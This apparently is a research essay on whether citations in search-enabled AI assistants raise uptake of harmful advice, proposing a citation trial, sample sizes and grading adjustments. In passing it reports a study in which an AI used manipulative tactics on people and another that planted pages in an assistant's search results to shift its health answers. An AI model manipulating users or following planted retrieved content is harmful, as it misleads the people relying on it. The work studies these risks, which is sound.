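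Suppose an assistant without search gives harmful answers to 4% of questions, and 20% of the people who receive those answers act on them. Then 0.80% of questions lead to a harmful action. Now suppose that adding search and citations lowers the rate of harmful answers to 3%. If the share of people who act on them rises to 24%, only 0.72% of questions lead to a harmful action, so the change reduces harm. If the share rises to 30%, the figure is 0.90%, so the change increases harm. The two effects cancel out at 26.7%, because a rise of one third in the share who act offsets a fall of one quarter in the rate of harmful answers.

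The trust experiments suggest a smaller rise. Links raised trust by about 0.07 standard deviations in Li and Aral's experiment and 0.17 in Ding and colleagues'. If people act when their trust passes a fixed threshold, and trust follows a bell curve, these effects would raise uptake from 20% to about 22% and 25%, respectively. Reaching 26.7% would take an effect of about 0.22 standard deviations. This conversion is rough because it assumes that trust alone determines action and that links affect trust in harmful answers as much as in others.

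We also don't know whether search lowers the rate of harmful answers. The clinical tools in Wu and colleagues' benchmark did well, but they may differ from general models in more than search. Dong and colleagues asked an assistant 1,000 yes-or-no health questions with search on and off. Its answer changed in 46 cases, often toward accepting a risky or unproven treatment. A different paper with the same name, *SafeSearch* (2025), found that small models gave harmful outputs more often with search. Training for safety as well as usefulness cut these outputs by over 90% compared with training for usefulness alone, so the problem seems fixable, at least in small models that search an old copy of Wikipedia. If search raises the rate of harmful answers and citations raise their uptake, both effects increase harm, so there is no trade-off between them to calculate.

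Severity complicates the calculation because search may prevent some kinds of mistakes and not others. Suppose the 4% consists of 3% minor mistakes, with a severity of 1, and 1% serious ones, with a severity of 20. At 20% uptake, expected harm is 0.20 × (3 + 20) = 4.6 points per 100 questions. If search removes a third of the minor mistakes but none of the serious ones, and uptake rises to 24%, expected harm rises to 0.24 × (2 + 20) = 5.3 points, even though fewer people act on harmful answers. An evaluation therefore has to multiply rate, uptake and severity for each kind of mistake before adding the results.

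People can't act on a warning that an answer leaves out, so evaluations of omissions need to measure uptake differently, by how many people fail to take a precaution they would otherwise have taken. Citations could increase that number by making an incomplete answer look thorough, or reduce it if the cited page includes the warning.

### A trial that isolates the citation

Kim and colleagues' quiz is the best existing model for measuring uptake. But all of its links led to real, relevant pages, and its main outcome was an answer to a quiz question. A fuller trial would keep the wording of each answer fixed and test both correct and harmful answers under each of five citation conditions.

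| Citation | What a reader who clicks finds under a correct answer | What a reader who clicks finds under a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | No link to click | No link to click |
| Supporting | Confirmation of good advice | Confirmation of the mistake |
| Contradicting | A reason to doubt good advice | Evidence of the mistake |
| Irrelevant | A page on the topic without the claim | A page on the topic without the claim |
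| Invented | An error message | An error message |

The outcome should be a decision in which participants can lose money. For example, they could receive a small bonus and spend part of it on one of two made-up insurance policies for a simulated trip. The AI would tell them which policy covers lost luggage. In the harmful version of its answer, it would name the wrong policy, and anyone who bought that policy would lose money when the simulated luggage disappeared. The contradicting page could be the policy's terms, and the supporting page could be a consumer website with the same mistake.

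All four kinds of citation should look the same until someone clicks, with the same site name and the same number of links. In the earlier studies, people who opened a source may have been more doubtful than those who didn't. This design solves that problem because participants can't know what a link leads to when they decide to click it. The people who open a supporting page should therefore resemble those who open a contradicting one, and any difference in how many follow the advice, beyond sampling error, is due to the page.

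Suppose a quarter of participants click the citation, and 60% of the group whose cited page supports the harmful advice follow that advice, compared with 50% of the group whose page contradicts it. Participants who don't click see the same thing in both groups, so the whole 10-point difference must come from those who do. Among them, the difference is 40 points (10 ÷ 0.25).

The effect of a link that nobody opens is harder to isolate. Comparing people who don't click with the group that had no links brings back the problem of self-selection. The trial could include another version that names the source without linking to it. That would measure the effect of the name alone, although a source that people can't open may reassure them less than a working link.

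The researchers would need to log hovering, clicks, time spent on each page and any separate searches. They should get consent for recording without mentioning their interest in sources, since that would encourage people to check them. The logs would also let them see whether people opened a page only after deciding, when reading it could no longer protect them.

A follow-up two or three weeks later could offer people a similar choice without the AI. They may remember the claim but forget its source. Any effect of citations could then fade, or a contradiction they read could lose its influence. Noels and colleagues report that the effects of AI conversations on voters in Lin and colleagues' experiments partly persisted for more than a month, so a delayed effect of citations is at least plausible.

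### How many people the trial needs

The number of people needed per version, when each person makes one decision, is approximately

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of people who act in the two groups. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. To detect a difference between 50% and 55%, a trial needs 7.85 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 people in each group.

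| Question | People per version | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Does one kind of citation change uptake from 50% to 55%? | 1,560 | 3,120 |
| The same, with all ten versions included | 1,560 | 15,600 |
| Does a citation's effect on harmful answers differ by 5 points from its effect on correct ones? | 3,120 | 12,480 |
| The same, with all ten versions included | 3,120 | 31,200 |
| Does one kind of citation change uptake from 50% to 51%? | 39,200 | 78,400 |

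The third question is whether citations help people tell good advice from bad. Answering it means estimating an interaction, a difference between two differences, which takes four groups instead of two. The additional groups add sampling error, so matching the precision of a simple comparison requires each group to be twice as large and the total sample to be four times as large.

These numbers are minimums. A researcher who tests four kinds of citation against the same control group has four chances of a false positive. The simplest correction for this raises the requirement from 1,560 to about 2,220 people per version. If a fifth of participants don't return for the follow-up, the trial must recruit a quarter more people to keep the same precision at the follow-up.

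Even so, a trial with all ten versions is feasible, since Akbulut and colleagues recruited about 10,000 people and Hackenburg and colleagues nearly 77,000. A smaller first stage could use only harmful answers, with no citation, a supporting page or a contradicting page. It would need about 4,700 people, not counting the extra needed to correct for multiple comparisons, and would cover the most worrying case, in which a reader checks the citation and finds that the page supports the mistake.

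Researchers can also save money by asking each person several questions. If each participant makes eight decisions, and decisions by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, those eight provide as much information as 4.7 people who each make one. Each version then needs about 330 people instead of 1,560. Each person should see only one kind of citation, because some of Kim and colleagues' participants became suspicious when links were missing from some answers. But someone who opens one dead link may distrust everything that follows, so researchers should also analyze the first decision separately. The questions should come from a large pool, since an effect measured on only eight questions may not hold for others.

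The fewer people click, the larger the effect of checking must be for the trial to detect it. If a quarter of the 1,560 people in each version open the page, the trial can reliably detect a difference of about 10 points between the 390 who saw a supporting page and the 390 who saw a contradicting one. At the 1% rate that Pew observed on Google, only about 16 people in each version would click, and the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 50 points or more. Researchers may therefore have to use tasks that encourage more checking than people do in daily life, then estimate the overall effect at lower rates of checking.

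### Harmless stand-ins and real stakes

Akbulut and colleagues used harmless stand-ins in their experiments because researchers can't give people dangerous medical advice to see who follows it. The supplements, funds and campaign groups were all fictitious, and so were the purchases and donations. An ethics committee at Google DeepMind, chaired by independent academics, oversaw the work. Afterwards, participants watched a video, read an explanation of what had been invented and had to take a quiz on it.

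A citation trial needs extra precautions because participants must be able to open the sources. Akbulut and colleagues barred participants from leaving the browser window so that they couldn't discover that the campaign groups didn't exist. In a citation trial, researchers would have to build the source pages themselves and host them inside the experiment. They should also keep these pages off the public web, where search engines and AI assistants could find them. Dong and colleagues similarly inserted their planted pages into the search results an assistant received, because manipulating real search rankings could have harmed ordinary users.

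The three-week follow-up requires researchers to delay the debriefing, because they can't measure whether a false belief lasts if they correct it immediately. In the meantime, participants believe something false. The delay is easier to justify when the claim is about an invented insurance policy, which nobody can act on outside the study, than when it is about a real drug. In the debriefing, researchers should correct the false page as well as the false answer, and they should pay everyone the full bonus whatever they chose.

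Critics can object that losing part of a $3 bonus is nothing like risking a seizure. People may check more carefully when their health is at stake, or they may be too frightened to check. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments involved no real-world harm. They also point out that the European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, which no ethical experiment could reproduce.

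The objection applies more to the trial's overall level of uptake than to the effect of citations. If 50% of participants follow wrong advice about insurance, we still know little about how many would take a double dose of warfarin. The proportional effect of adding a link may carry over better to such decisions, but that is an assumption. Researchers could partly test this assumption by offering some participants a $1 bonus and others $20. If the effect of citations shrinks as the bonus grows, applying it to medical decisions would probably overstate the harm. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, the stakes made little difference to whether people said they had followed personal advice, which is mildly encouraging for experiments with small stakes.

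Harmless stand-ins are less useful for studying accurate information that helps someone hurt others. Researchers could ask novices to carry out a harmless but difficult procedure, using the same AI instructions with and without citations. The comparison would test whether sources help people find and correct errors, an effect the existing novice trials did not isolate. But it would not show whether a citation makes someone who wants to cause harm more willing to try.

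### Cheaper measures

Few developers will run a trial with thousands of people for every new model, but a language model that plays the reader is a doubtful substitute for measuring how citations affect uptake. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* recommends systematic testing with human users before a health assistant's public release, because simulated patients did not predict the failures that occurred with real ones. In Akbulut and colleagues' work, the AI used manipulative tactics more often in simulated conversations than in real ones.

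It is more useful to grade each answer twice, with and without its citations. The score without citations measures whether the advice is harmful, and the difference between the scores measures how much the citations sway the grader. Numbered links are easy to remove, but removing the name of a hospital or journal from a sentence can change the claim. Graders can also limit the influence of citations by listing the recommended actions first, as Wu and colleagues' grader does. That grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

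A grader that reads only an answer's text misses harm on the linked pages. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for a private person's home address even when it is available online, so a grader that tests this policy needs to open the links.

OpenAI already adjusts HealthBench scores for length, because the test can reward longer answers. On the professional version, an answer loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so its score fell from 68.2 to 64.7. A similar adjustment for citations could subtract the points a grader adds when links are included but the text is otherwise unchanged. It should correct only this bias, because penalizing every link would also penalize links that help readers.

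Scoring citation support separately would show what readers could learn by checking the sources. Seo and colleagues scored whether each source was suitable, whether its purpose fit the question, and whether the answer reported it faithfully. Only 0.42% of citations failed all three tests, exactly the share expected if the three kinds of failure were unrelated. A citation's score on one test is therefore of little use in predicting its scores on the others.

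Citation support shouldn't simply offset harm in a combined score, because a harmful claim would then score better when its source backs it up. It would be more informative to count separately the harmful claims whose sources support them, contradict them, don't mention them or don't exist.

### Whether to weight harm scores by uptake

An evaluation could account for uptake, meaning how likely people are to act on an answer, by multiplying the severity of each harmful answer by a weight, for example 1.2 if the answer has citations and 1 if it doesn't. The main argument for this is that every harm score already depends on an assumption about uptake. Counting all harmful answers equally means assuming that people are equally likely to act on each of them, which is implausible for an answer that recommends drinking bleach and one that recommends a slightly excessive dose of a common painkiller.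 A weight would also give developers a reason to test how they present answers as well as what the answers contain.

The main argument against weighting harm scores for citations is that nobody knows the right weight. Trust ratings suggest a weight slightly above 1, while Kim and colleagues' quiz suggests one below 1 when the sources are good. The weight probably also varies with the topic, the reader and the display. With the wrong weight, developers could improve their scores by removing citations, which protect readers who check them. Developers could also make answers vague and unconvincing, which would make readers less likely to follow good advice as well as bad.

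Under either argument, a developer can report the rate, the severity and any evidence on uptake separately, without choosing a single weight now, and state the weight at which its conclusion would change. In the earlier example, search lowered the rate of harmful answers from 4% to 3%, so the assistant with search is safer unless citations multiply uptake by more than 1.33. Readers can use that result whether they think a multiplier of 1.1 is realistic or fear one of 1.5. Reporting results this way also doesn't reward removing links.

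A trial can then test whether the true multiplier is below the limit. Suppose it finds uptake of 20% without citations and 24% with them, among 1,680 people in each group. The multiplier is 1.2, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.06 to 1.36. This result would show that citations increase uptake, but it would narrowly fail to rule out an increase large enough to cancel the benefit of search. Ruling that out would take about 2,500 people in each group.
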